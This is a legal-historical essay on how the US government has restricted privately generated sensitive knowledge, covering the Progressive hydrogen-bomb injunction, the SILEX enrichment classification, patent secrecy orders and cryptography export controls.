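American courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional, and the government must meet a heavy burden to obtain one. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) the Supreme Court accepted that exceptions might exist, such as stopping someone from publishing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. Forty years later, in *New York Times Co. v. United States*, it refused by six votes to three to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions about Vietnam. The majority did not agree on a single test. Justice Potter Stewart thought publication would probably harm the national interest, but that the harm would not be direct, immediate and irreparable.

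Warren gave three reasons for treating *The Progressive* differently from the Pentagon Papers case. The Pentagon Papers described events three to twenty years old. The government had not explained convincingly how they affected national security, beyond causing embarrassment. In *The Progressive*'s case, Congress had passed a specific law against communicating the information and had authorized injunctions to enforce it.

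The statute is the best of these reasons, since the government had no comparable law to rely on in 1971. But a statute cannot override the First Amendment, so the restraint could still have been unconstitutional. The point about embarrassment understates what the government had shown in 1971, at least in Stewart's view. Warren also concluded that he could have issued the injunction without the statute, because publishing the article met Stewart's standard and was comparable to revealing troop movements in wartime.

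The comparison with a troopship's sailing date is doubtful, because a ship may be sunk within days of the date becoming known, whereas a country that read Morland's article would still have had years of work ahead of it. Entin (1980) criticized the decision in a law review note titled "*United States v. Progressive, Inc.*: The Faustian Bargain and the First Amendment". The government had not claimed that the danger was immediate or inevitable, only that publication would substantially increase the risk of hydrogen bombs spreading. Warren's findings differ on how certain and immediate the harm would be. In one he wrote that publication "could materially reduce" the time that certain countries needed to develop a hydrogen bomb, and in another that it "will result in direct, immediate and irreparable damage".

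A "disparity of risk" seems to have decided the matter for Warren. If he wrongly ruled against the magazine, he would seriously infringe its rights, but a later court could correct the mistake. A mistaken ruling against the government might "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He added that the public did not need technical details to debate nuclear policy.

Warren reasonably gave great weight to an irreversible catastrophe, but he did not estimate how likely it was or how much the article would add to the risk. Without such an estimate, the same argument would justify suppressing almost anything that might conceivably contribute to a nuclear war. The argument also shifts the burden of uncertainty onto the publisher, although prior restraint law is supposed to put it on the government.

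Warren was uneasy about the result. The Federation of American Scientists had urged both sides to settle and warned that similar conflicts could arise over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA. Warren offered to appoint two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer or retired judge as mediators, and gave the parties until two o'clock that afternoon to accept. They did not agree, and he issued the injunction.

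### The library reports and the Hansen letter

Over the next six months, it became much harder to argue that the injunction was protecting a secret. Dmitri Rotow, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union, found two Livermore weapons reports on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the country's other main weapons laboratory. Officials had declassified them by mistake, and the public had been able to read them for several years. In June the government agreed that one of the reports revealed what it had called the essential secret of the hydrogen bomb.

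The magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, citing the reports and several recent newspaper and magazine articles. He refused on June 15. In a second opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), he held that declassifying the reports by mistake had not put them in the public domain, and that the government could still prevent further disclosure. He dismissed the articles as too speculative and general to compare with Morland's.

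The ruling on the library reports is hard to defend. The Act's exclusion for declassified data makes no express exception for data declassified by mistake. Warren relied on an earlier appeals court ruling that classified information is not in the public domain until an official discloses it. The court reasoned that readers trust an official source more than a rumor. But the Livermore reports were official documents, so the same reasoning suggests that they revealed a good deal. Warren left the injunction in place even though he could not tell whether foreign scientists or spies had read the reports, a question he called "a matter of conjecture".

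The lawsuit itself revealed information. In April a group of scientists at Argonne wrote to Senator John Glenn to complain that the government's court statements tacitly confirmed that Morland's design was broadly right, which nobody could have learned from unclassified sources. The Energy Department classified their letter after Glenn's subcommittee forwarded it. *The Daily Californian*, a student newspaper in Berkeley, printed excerpts on June 11. The Department obtained a court order against further publication, but the newspaper printed the whole letter two days later.

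The magazine appealed to the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago. The government now argued that the First Amendment did not protect technical data. The court refused to speed up the appeal because the magazine's lawyers had given up the right to a quick hearing. Morland and the editors learned only from the court that their lawyers had done this.

By then Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer in California whose hobby was collecting information about nuclear weapons, had begun to worry that it was illegal. He had earlier run a contest to design a hydrogen bomb, to be won by the first person whose design the Energy Department classified. On August 27 he wrote to Senator Charles Percy, describing what he had worked out from public sources and including his own design. He had not seen Morland's article, and his design was not as good. He also accused several government scientists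 of leaking secrets themselves, and sent copies of the letter to newspapers.

The Department declared Hansen's letter classified and obtained a restraining order against *The Daily Californian*. But on September 16 another newspaper, the *Madison Press Connection*, published the letter. The government then moved to drop its cases against both *The Progressive* and *The Daily Californian* as moot, arguing that publication had left nothing for a court to protect. *The Progressive* ran Morland's article in its November issue.

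The government's explanation is not entirely convincing. It had argued in June that Morland's article was far more accurate and detailed than anything else in print. It could have made the same argument in September, because Hansen's design was inferior to Morland's. Perhaps officials decided that the injunction could no longer do much good, or did not want to risk losing on appeal. Either way, withdrawing let the government avoid a ruling that might have limited the Act.

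### What the case left unsettled

The Seventh Circuit's decision in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, dated October 1, 1979, consists of one word, "dismissed." The court did not say whether Warren had been right. No appeals court in the case decided whether the First Amendment allows Congress to make privately produced nuclear information secret from the moment it is created, and the question remains untested.

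*United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, an encyclopedia entry (Parker, 2009), says that Warren's opinion still provides precedent for later decisions about classification. It does so only in a weak sense, because a trial court's ruling may persuade other judges but does not bind them. Warren was also deciding only whether the government was likely to win, on written evidence and under great time pressure. The case does show that the government can persuade a federal judge to block a magazine article for six months, and that delay may matter more to a publisher than who would eventually have won.

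The case leaves the status of wholly independent work even less certain. Morland had toured government plants and questioned government employees, so a later court could treat his article as partly a product of access that the Energy Department had given him. No court has decided what would happen to someone who worked only from published books and their own calculations.

The Justice Department announced in September 1980 that it would not prosecute alleged violations of the Atomic Energy Act in the two newspaper and magazine disputes. At hearings, committees in both houses of Congress examined the idea that information could be classified at birth, but Congress left the Act's provisions on it unchanged.

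## Uranium enrichment by laser and other nuclear work done privately

When companies have produced nuclear knowledge, the US government has tended to negotiate with them rather than sue. A company that hopes to sell a nuclear technology has its own reasons to keep it secret. It usually also needs a federal license or contract, which gives officials considerable leverage. The main example is SILEX, a laser-based uranium enrichment method that a private company invented in Australia. The Energy Department classified parts of it in 2001, and companies have kept developing it under government supervision.

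Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that undergoes fission in a reactor. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, and most commercial reactors need 3 to 5 percent. Weapons need much higher concentrations, but a cheaper way to make reactor fuel may also be a cheaper way to make bomb material.

### Gas centrifuges in the 1960s

Officials first faced this problem with the gas centrifuge, which separates isotopes by spinning uranium gas very fast. The Austrian scientist Gernot Zippe greatly improved the design in the late 1950s and described his results in a 1960 report. *Supplying enriched uranium*, an August 1973 article by Abajian and Fishman, describes the report as the last unclassified publication on centrifuge technology in the United States. Around the time of Zippe's report, the American company Thor-Westcliffe was planning a small experimental plant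 to study the economics of the process.

Burr's *The United States and Gas Centrifuge Technology* traces how the Eisenhower administration decided to restrict the technology. Atomic Energy Commission chairman John McCone knew that secrecy might fail but thought it "worth trying". In 1960 the United States reached an understanding on classification with Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands. A. Q. Khan, who later led Pakistan's enrichment program, still stole centrifuge technology, which then spread to Iran and North Korea.

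The Commission also kept private industry out of enrichment until about 1971, when it decided that companies should build the next plants. It gave seven companies, including General Electric and Westinghouse, access to classified information on centrifuges and the older gaseous diffusion process. They could then do their own research.

Secrecy still made it hard to plan a business. Abajian and Fishman complained that the Commission had not declassified precise cost figures, so nobody could publish a detailed comparison of the two processes. They wanted it to release at least the economic data so companies could discuss financing more freely with investors. Both men were executives at Electro-Nucleonics, one of the seven companies, so they had an interest in the outcome. But their complaint is plausible, since a new diffusion plant would cost about a billion dollars and investors would want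 to know whether centrifuges could undercut it. Companies had other reasons to hesitate, including antitrust review and possible competition from the government's own plants.

### KMS Fusion

KMS Fusion, a company in Ann Arbor, Michigan, hoped to build small power reactors that would use lasers to compress pellets of hydrogen fuel until the hydrogen fused. Its chief scientist, Keith Brueckner, recalled the project in an interview with the historian Alex Wellerstein (*Interview of Keith Brueckner*, 2008).

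Brueckner began the research with a grant from the Atomic Energy Commission and took his results to KMS Industries, for which he already did classified consulting. In 1969 the Commission's security staff told him that the work was classified and that he had to stop. He and Keeve Siegel, the head of KMS, took their case to the Commission, and its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, eventually let them continue. Brueckner remembered a delay of only a few months and thought officials had been strict but reasonable. Wellerstein notes that the dealings seem less friendly in letters from the time.

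KMS hired about 40 scientists, but the details of their work stayed classified. Brueckner was upset when John Nuckolls and colleagues at the Livermore weapons laboratory published a paper on laser fusion in 1972, because it included points that secrecy had kept out of his own earlier papers. Livermore was competing with KMS and, as a government laboratory, was better placed to get its ideas declassified. This may have disadvantaged the company for longer than the initial delay did.

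Brueckner's patent applications also led the government to declassify Nuckolls's earliest work on the subject, according to the science news site Inverse. Brueckner filed one of those applications in July 1970 and received the patent in October 1981, though it is unclear how much of the delay was due to secrecy.

The company could still announce results, and on May 13, 1974, it issued a press release about neutrons that it believed came from fusion, as Physics Today's *KMS claims thermonuclear neutrons from laser implosion* (1974) reported. But the reactor proved much harder to build than Brueckner's calculations had suggested, and he left that year. By 1976 KMS was working under a government contract, according to GAO's *The Participation of KMS Fusion, Inc* (1978), a review by Congress's auditors. For classification purposes, its work under that contract was no longer privately generated.

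Even the early work was not fully independent. Brueckner had advised Los Alamos in 1953 and knew how the hydrogen bomb worked. He accepted that this knowledge had probably influenced his first laser designs. The government could therefore have claimed some control over his research without relying on the born-secret rule.

### The 2001 decision on SILEX

SILEX is a better test of the rule. The Australian company Silex Systems invented the process and had been developing it since 1992. In 1996 the American enrichment company USEC bought the rights to evaluate and further develop it.

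The Department of Energy's *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process* (2001) announced that the Secretary of Energy had classified as Restricted Data "certain privately generated information concerning an innovative isotope separation process". The notice is dated June 19 and appeared in the *Federal Register* on June 26. Joseph Mahaley, acting director of the Department's Office of Security and Emergency Operations, signed it. He did not name the Secretary or give the date of the decision, and he identified the classified information only as pertaining to "certain elements of the SILEX process".

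An official told *Secrecy News*, the newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, that the classification process had been "non-adversarial" and that the owners would not contest it (*DOE Classifies Privately Held Info*, 2001). The owners had little reason to object, since they wanted to sell an enrichment process and had little to gain from publishing it. But because they agreed, once again no court considered whether the government may classify private nuclear work.

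#### Whether this was the first use of the power

Secrecy News called the decision the first in over twenty years to classify information from outside government under the Atomic Energy Act. It was also the first to produce a *Federal Register* notice under the Department's 1998 rule on privately generated information. Six years later, the newsletter's author, Steven Aftergood, called the case "the rarest of birds" in classification policy (*A Glimpse of the SILEX Uranium Enrichment Process*, 2007).

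Secrecy News once described SILEX as the only such case ever, but later published a correction. Andrew Weston-Dawkes, then director of the Department's Office of Classification, recalled at least one other, involving a different laser method of separating isotopes. Bryan Siebert, a former director of the office, remembered that officials had also considered some of KMS Fusion's technology classified.

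SILEX was therefore probably the first use of the power under the 1998 rule, but not the first time the government had classified private nuclear work. No later use seems to be publicly known, although Weston-Dawkes gave no date for his example.

The correction also distinguishes SILEX from *The Progressive* case. The government already had the information in Howard Morland's article and had classified it long before he wrote. SILEX was a new invention, so by classifying it the government claimed authority over knowledge that had not come from its own programs.

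#### Inventors outside the United States

The Department of Energy's rule in 2001, preserved in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Privately generated restricted data* (2013), required the Secretary or Deputy Secretary to decide whether to classify private work by any "persons" without a government contract. The Department's current rule requires this only for "persons in the United States". An Australian company in Silex's position might now lose that protection, because the Director of the Office of Classification could decide instead.

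### What secrecy required of the companies

An American classification decision could not by itself control a laboratory in Australia. Clinton (1999), in *Message to the Congress Transmitting the Australia-United States Peaceful Nuclear Technology Transfer*, explained that developing SILEX might require the United States to send Restricted Data to Australia. The two countries' general 1979 nuclear agreement did not allow such transfers, so they negotiated a special one.

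The two governments signed the *Agreement for Cooperation between Australia and the United States of America* on October 28, 1999. In letters exchanged the same day, they extended it to information Australia had already sent, if they later determined that this information was Restricted Data. They had therefore allowed for classification well over a year before it happened.

The agreement's main conditions for the companies were:

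- **Staff.** Only people with a security clearance, granted after a background investigation, could have access to Restricted Data, and they had to need it for an authorized purpose. The government supplying the data could restrict access further.
- **Handling.** Restricted Data had to carry classification markings, and anyone sending it electronically had to encrypt it.
- **Location.** Work in Australia could include research and development but not the construction of an enrichment plant, unless the two governments amended the agreement.
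- **Use.** Nobody could use the transferred data, or uranium from plants covered by the agreement, for any military purpose. Enriching uranium to 20 percent or more in those plants required both governments' consent.
- **Exports.** The United States could send low-enriched uranium from such plants to destinations on an agreed list, which initially consisted of Canada, Egypt, the European atomic energy community, Japan, South Korea and Switzerland.

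Australia then brought the agreement under its own nuclear safeguards law. According to an explanatory statement by the Australian Government (2000), this law authorizes nuclear activities only as far as they are consistent with Australia's obligations under such agreements. The conditions therefore affected what Silex could lawfully do in Australia, whether or not American law applied there.

The ban on military use excluded the US armed forces as a customer. Clinton told Congress that uranium from SILEX could not go into nuclear weapons or naval reactors, and that the Energy Department would make sure other enrichment technologies were available for those needs. But this restriction came from assurances to Australia and would presumably have applied even if the Department had classified nothing.

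The companies could still discuss the process in general terms. In 2007 a Los Alamos paper described it publicly in what Aftergood called "some fresh detail". The companies could also license the technology, but only to a partner able to meet the security conditions, which probably ruled out many potential buyers.

The Atomic Energy Act may not allow the government to demand clearances for private work. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) reprints a law review article arguing that it does not. The article concludes that if the Act covers privately developed information at all, only its criminal provisions on espionage apply. It relies on *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), in which the Supreme Court held that the government needs explicit authorization for security measures of doubtful constitutionality.

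This is a serious argument, but it would not have helped the owners of SILEX much. Anyone who wants to build an enrichment plant in the United States needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and is unlikely to get one while refusing to follow security rules. In practice, a company can keep, develop and license a classified technology if it uses staff with security clearances and accepts government supervision. This arrangement would have done little for *The Progressive*, which wanted to publish its information.

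### From the first license to the Paducah plant

USEC withdrew from the project in 2003, according to *Clandestine project threatens nuclear non-proliferation*, an article in the Australian activist newspaper Green Left. The withdrawal came two years after the classification decision, but there is no clear evidence that secrecy was the reason. An attendee at Silex's annual meeting that year recalled its chief executive, Michael Goldsworthy, saying that Australia's foreign minister was helping to "open doors overseas".

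Green Left also reports Greenpeace's claim that Australia changed its law in 2003 to stop the country's radiation regulator from revealing anything about Silex's operations. Greenpeace opposed the project, so the claim needs some caution. If it is right, the secrecy limited both what the company could publish and what Australians could learn about a nuclear site in their own country.

Silex found another American partner in General Electric, which signed an exclusive license to develop the process in the United States, according to Laser Focus World's *Laser Isotope Separation*. Global Laser Enrichment now holds that license and applied to build a plant at Paducah, Kentucky, that would recover usable uranium from the Energy Department's stocks of depleted uranium.

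The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed the plant on November 30, 2026. Its review took 16 months, two months less than scheduled, according to the commission's *NRC Licenses World’s First Commercial Laser Uranium Enrichment Plant* (2026). The plant's use of classified technology evidently did not prevent a fairly quick review. World Nuclear News' *NRC issues licence for world's first commercial laser enrichment plant* (2026) reports that the Energy Department has also helped pay for the project, so the department that classified parts of the process is now supporting its commercial use.

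The license allows the plant to supply enrichment equal to 47 percent of what American reactor operators bought in 2025, according to Mercer's *NRC Licenses First New Laser Uranium Enrichment Plant in Nearly 15 Years* (2026). Despite the secrecy, the Canadian uranium company Cameco agreed in September 2026 to buy everything the plant produces, according to World Nuclear News' *Cameco in offtake agreement for US laser enrichment plant* (2026).

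34 years after Silex began work, nobody has produced reactor fuel commercially with its process. Mercer puts the cost of the plant at $1.76 billion and says the target for commercial production is 2030, but Global Laser Enrichment has not made a final decision to invest. It is hard to tell how much of the delay classification caused, since enrichment plants are expensive and the project also lost its first American partner.

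The special agreement with Australia lasts 30 years from its entry into force, so it will expire at around the time the plant is due to open unless the governments extend it. The two countries' 2010 general agreement would not replace it, because it does not permit transfers of Restricted Data, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Australia Civilian Nuclear Cooperation*. Even if the special agreement expired, the companies would not be free to publish, because its confidentiality rules continue for as long as either country holds Restricted Data covered by it.

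## Academic cryptography and patent secrecy orders

No law makes discoveries in cryptography, the study of codes and ciphers, secret from the moment they are made. When American academics began to publish serious research in the field in the 1970s, officials who wanted to keep some of it secret had to use laws written for other purposes, mainly patent law and export controls. The agency most concerned was the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the US government's communications.

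### The dispute of 1977 to 1981

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which was planning a symposium with several important papers on cryptography. He warned that presenting them might expose the authors and the institute to prosecution under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976. Wallerstein (1982) recounts in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* that Meyer gave only his home address but turned out to work for the NSA. A Senate committee later found that he had acted on his own.

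The institute went ahead, and the government did nothing. But some graduate students had their faculty advisers present their papers, so that their universities would support them if there was legal trouble. One employee's private letter had changed how researchers behaved, and no official had to defend the employee's interpretation of the law.

#### The orders on Davida and Nicolai

George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, invented an encryption device with a grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF). A foundation affiliated with the university applied for a patent on it in October 1977. On April 21, 1978, Davida received a secrecy order, which forbids a patent applicant to disclose the invention. The order, which the NSA had requested, listed penalties of up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. It gave no reason or end date and did not explain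 how to appeal.

Newspapers across the country picked up the story, and the Patent Office withdrew the order in June. Bremer (1978), in *Letter from Howard W. Bremer to Reagan Scurlock*, explained that the applicants had not used the formal remedies and that the university's administration had apparently got the order lifted through its own contacts. Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, called the order a bureaucratic error because the material was already in the open literature. Middle managers had made the decision, and the agency had no internal procedure for challenging it. Inman then had a higher-level committee review requests for secrecy orders.

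Carl Nicolai and his fellow inventors in Seattle received a secrecy order around the same time. They had designed an inexpensive voice scrambler for radio conversations and planned to sell it. Neither the NSA's research directorate nor its communications security directorate thought the device should be classified, according to an agency history excerpted in Vumetric's *Newly Declassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021). Others in the agency disagreed. Inman personally decided to request the order, and told the journal *Science* that when in doubt, "we should err on the side of national security".

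Senator Warren Magnuson asked the Secretary of Commerce to give the inventors a hearing. They never got one, but the NSA eventually reported that the danger was "less severe than originally perceived", according to Reason's *Data Privacy*. The order ended on October 11, 1978.

Neither case reached a court. Davida and Nicolai got their orders lifted within months, but they had support from newspapers, a university or a senator. An inventor without such help might have waited much longer.

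#### Inman's call for controls

Inman's interview with *Science*, published in October 1978, was the first that any NSA director had given to the press. He indicated that he would like authority similar to what the Atomic Energy Act gives officials over nuclear information. In a speech the following January, he said he was concerned because academics might rediscover the methods the NSA used to read foreign codes, and foreign governments would then improve their codes. Academics might also publish principles on which the NSA's own encryption devices depended.

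These concerns were reasonable. Wallerstein notes that some American encoding equipment in use in 1982 dated from soon after the Second World War, so one published discovery could shorten the life of many machines. But Inman could not give examples in public, and he testified at a House hearing in March 1980 that none of the ideas published so far were new to the government. The NSA was more worried about what researchers might find ten years later. Outsiders therefore found it hard to judge whether new controls were necessary.

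Inman proposed that restrictions cover only "a central core of critical cryptologic information", that the government have to persuade a court, perhaps a special one with security precautions, and that anyone who lost money receive prompt compensation. On paper, this was more protective than the secrecy orders already available to him, which need no court approval.

Davida told the same hearing that basic research was very difficult to separate from applications, because a microprocessor could turn a theoretical procedure into a working machine almost overnight. This weakens the case for restricting only applications, but it also helps explain why the NSA worried about theoretical papers. In the researchers' favor, Wallerstein argues that businesses needed strong encryption to protect themselves from fraud and sabotage, so too much secrecy could harm national security.

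The NSA also had some influence through research grants. From 1977 the NSF sent cryptography proposals to the NSA for review. In August 1980 the NSF told Leonard Adleman, a co-inventor of the RSA encryption system, that it would not fund parts of his proposal. The NSA wanted to fund them itself. Adleman refused, partly because he did not know what would happen if the agency tried to classify his work.

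The NSF gave him the grant in December after all, but required him to submit any potentially classifiable results before publishing them and wait up to 60 days for a decision. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology objected to the same condition in a grant to Ronald Rivest, another of the RSA inventors, and negotiated different wording. Under the executive order then in force, officials could not have imposed such a condition on a researcher who took no government money.

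#### Voluntary review

The American Council on Education, an association of universities, responded to Inman's call by setting up the Public Cryptography Study Group. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators, Davida and the NSA's general counsel. The chairman, Werner Baum, had been chancellor of Davida's campus when the secrecy order arrived.

The group first considered a compulsory system, in which authors would have to send the NSA every paper on cryptography before publishing it. It rejected this, partly because its members had no security clearances and felt unable to assess how much secrecy was needed. In 1981 it recommended a voluntary trial instead:

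1. The NSA would consult the technical societies and then decide which research areas to cover.
2. It would invite authors to send it their manuscripts at the same time as they submitted them to journals.
3. It would return each manuscript promptly and explain, as far as it could, any deletions, changes or delays it wanted.
4. An author who disagreed could ask for a second opinion from a committee of five, two appointed by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.
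5. Authors and journals could ignore the result.

Only Davida dissented. He feared that a voluntary system would be a first step toward a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as evidence that controls were needed.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers. It raised security concerns about two, and in both cases the authors and the agency reached an agreement. The record is good, but it covers only the papers that people chose to send. The NSA still worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through, and that a journal's reviewers would already have the manuscript while the agency was reading it.

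Wallerstein thought cryptography suited this kind of review unusually well. The field had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and one agency had the technical expertise to judge the papers. These conditions disappeared as the field grew, and the arrangement seems to have faded away without becoming compulsory. The NSA made a similar request in 1989, when it asked Xerox not to publish a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle. Xerox agreed, but a copy reached the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet. The NSA was still relying on requests in 2026, when it asked for a pause over AI discoveries in cryptography.

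### How the Invention Secrecy Act works

The orders on Davida and Nicolai came under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. Congress had first allowed secrecy orders during the First World War, and the 1951 Act extended them into peacetime. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) issues the orders, but it has little say in the decision. The U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country* sets out the main steps for an invention in which the government has no property interest:

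1. The USPTO screens each new application. If it thinks that disclosure "might" harm national security, it lets defense agencies inspect the application. These include the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security Departments.
2. If the head of one of these agencies concludes that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", the USPTO has to issue the order. It cannot refuse because it finds the agency's reasons weak.
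3. The order lasts for up to one year. The agency can have it renewed each year, with no limit on the number of renewals, by determining that the national interest still requires secrecy.

A patent secrecy order can last longer without renewal in wartime or during a national emergency. The emergency President Harry Truman declared in 1950 kept some orders in force until March 1979 with no review required.

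When the government does have a property interest, only the agency holding it may request a secrecy order, and that agency need only find that disclosure "might" do harm. The House Committee on Government Operations complained in 1980 that the USPTO ignored this distinction and circulated such applications to other agencies. If the NSF grant gave the government a property interest in Davida's device, the NSA may have had no right to request the secrecy order on it. But it was unclear whether the limited rights the government usually gets from a grant count as a property interest.

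Most secrecy orders do not surprise the applicant. In fiscal year 1979, the USPTO received 107,409 applications, referred 4,829 to defense agencies and issued 243 secrecy orders. Of those orders, 200 covered applications that already carried classification markings when they arrived, mostly from the government or its contractors.

Private inventors get much less warning. Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, points out that the list of subjects used for screening is secret. A 1971 version is public and includes inflatable boats and solar generators, but the government blacked out nearly all the details in a 2009 version before releasing it. Nestor suggests publishing a less detailed list, which seems feasible because Britain has published a similar one with few deletions.

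#### Penalties and appeals

Anyone who knows of an order and willfully discloses the invention faces up to a $10,000 fine, two years in prison, or both. The USPTO can also treat the invention as abandoned, and the applicant then loses any claim to compensation. USPTO's *Secrecy Orders* (2022) explains that an order covers the invention in any form, not just the application. Some orders allow limited disclosure, such as filing patent applications in certain allied countries. In 1980 the USPTO maintained that an order continued even if the applicant abandoned the application.

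Applicants can petition the USPTO to lift an order, but the USPTO forwards the petition to the defense agency for a decision. Applicants can then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) estimates that the office will receive only about five such petitions a year. When the House committee investigated in 1980, no court had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was justified, and Nestor writes that challenges are still rare.

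Nestor also argues that some secrecy orders on private inventors may be unconstitutional prior restraints. The government could not stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, which it had created and classified itself, so it is hard to see why silencing people about their own inventions should be easier. Its best answer is probably that nobody has to apply for a patent. But this is less convincing if inventors do not know that they could lose the right to discuss their work by applying.

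#### Compensation

Inventors can seek compensation for harm caused by a secrecy order and for the government's use of the invention. They can apply once the USPTO tells them it would grant the patent if not for the order. If the inventor and the agency that requested the order cannot agree on an amount, the agency can pay up to 75 percent of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for more.

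The House committee called this right to compensation "more illusory than real". Inventors had filed only 29 claims with the Defense Department since 1945, about one for every thousand orders its patent board had requested, and the Department had denied ten. Defense agencies also argued that an inventor lost nothing if the government was the only potential buyer and did not use the invention. David Pelton Moore, who had invented a rubber-based explosive, testified that an order lasting only about a year had ended the United Mine Workers' interest in financing it.

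#### How many orders are in force

*Your patent sucks*, a video on patent law, reports that 6,543 secrecy orders were in force in fiscal year 2025 and that 18 new ones were imposed on private inventors. The USPTO calls orders of this kind "John Doe" orders. The total is consistent with the official count of 6,471 for the previous year, which Aftergood compiled in *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The number of new John Doe orders varies widely, from 43 in fiscal year 2018 to 25 in 2023 and none in 2024. These figures do not show how many older orders on private inventors are still in force.

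The NSA now rarely requests patent secrecy orders. In fiscal year 2024, it requested 2 of the 356 new orders, while the Navy and Air Force together requested 281. The NSA requested none in the previous four years.

### Avoiding the Act by not filing

Only a patent application can lead to a secrecy order under the Act, and the criminal penalty for disclosure requires an existing order. An inventor who publishes without ever filing an application therefore commits no offense under the Act. Inman recognized this in 1978, when he said that if Davida had published in academic journals "there would have been no question of a secrecy order".

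The Atomic Energy Act closes this gap for nuclear inventions by imposing a reporting duty that has no equivalent for cryptography. Under section 151, anyone who invents something useful in producing or using special nuclear material or atomic energy must report it to the government within 180 days, unless they describe it in a patent application within that time.

Inventors cannot get around the Act by filing only in another country, because anyone who makes an invention in the United States needs a license to file abroad until six months after filing at home. But they can often avoid a secrecy order by publishing before they apply. American law gives inventors a year after their own publication to apply for a patent, and an agency has little reason to request secrecy for something anyone can read. Nestor argues that the America Invents Act of 2011 weakened secrecy orders further. Since its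 main changes took effect in 2013, inventors can disclose more kinds of information abroad without losing their American rights, though they may still lose the right to a patent in countries with stricter rules.

Patent secrecy orders probably leave a large gap for AI. A developer can keep a training method as a trade secret and never apply for a patent, and a mathematician who only wants credit for a result has no reason to apply.

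### Source code and export controls in the 1990s

Export law covers even people who never apply for a patent. For many years the State Department treated encryption as a munition, and its rules applied to technical information as well as equipment. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (National Academies, 1996) describes how officials had applied such rules even to open scientific meetings inside the United States, reasoning that a foreigner in the audience might take the information home.

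The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel had advised in May 1978, around the time of the Davida dispute, that the rules were unconstitutional insofar as they required private scientists to get a license before disclosing cryptographic ideas. The State Department issued a clarification in 1980 but kept its controls on encryption software. By the 1990s people could send programs around the world over the internet, and two academics challenged the controls in court.

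#### Bernstein

In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at the University of California, Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he could publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. The Department told him he would need an export license, and he sued in 1995. The government argued that it was controlling what the program did, not what Bernstein had to say. The trial judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, held in 1996 that source code, the form in which people write and read programs, is speech.

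In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed two to one that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. Cryptographers used source code to explain their ideas precisely to each other, much as mathematicians use equations. The rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion to refuse a license, set no firm deadline for a final decision and did not let applicants challenge a refusal in court. The dissenting judge thought that source code was mainly a tool for controlling a computer.

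The Ninth Circuit withdrew the decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before the rehearing took place. A court dismissed the case in 2003, after the government said it did not intend to enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein's work. As in *The Progressive* case, the government changed course before a higher court could settle the question.

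#### Junger

Peter Junger, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. In 1997 the Commerce Department, which had taken over most encryption controls, decided that he needed a license for four of them. It also decided that he could freely export a printed chapter of his textbook that contained encryption code, but might need a license to export the same chapter electronically. The distinction had some logic, because typing in a program from a book takes time and introduces errors, but those obstacles would hardly have stopped a foreign government.

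The trial court ruled against Junger because it considered source code more functional than expressive. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit reversed, holding that the First Amendment protects source code as "an expressive means for the exchange of information and ideas about computer programming". This decision is still binding in the Sixth Circuit's region, unlike the Ninth Circuit's decision in its own. But the court said that because code is also functional, the government could regulate it if the rules served an important interest and restricted no more speech than necessary. It sent the case back to the trial court without deciding whether the encryption rules met this test.

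These cases help a researcher who publishes a new algorithm more than they help a company that releases an AI model. People write source code partly so that others can read it, whereas nobody can learn much by reading model weights. A developer could still argue that releasing weights communicates something to other researchers, but neither decision settles that.

### The exclusion for published information

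For most researchers, an exclusion in the export rules matters more than either court case. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations do not apply to unclassified technology or software that its owner has "published", meaning made available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further. Putting it in a library, presenting it at an open conference or posting it on a public website counts as publishing it. The exclusion also covers sending a manuscript to journal editors and reviewers with the intention of publishing it, so an author does not need an export license for peer review.

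A separate exclusion covers the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend, and are free, to publish. If a university lets a sponsor block publication on national security grounds, the project can therefore come back under export control. This gives universities another reason to resist conditions like those in Adleman's grant.

Encryption software has its own rule, which came out of the disputes of the 1990s. Authors can generally publish source code without a license. If the code uses nonstandard cryptography, they have to email its internet address to the Commerce Department and the NSA, but they don't have to wait for an answer.

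The exclusion applies only to unclassified information, so it would not protect an author whose work was already Restricted Data. It also does little for a company that keeps its technology private. Anthropic had not published the weights of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 when the government imposed export controls on them in June 2026, so it could not have relied on the exclusion for those weights. A developer that had already released a model's weights publicly would have had a much stronger argument.

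## The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012, and AI tests on biological and chemical weapons

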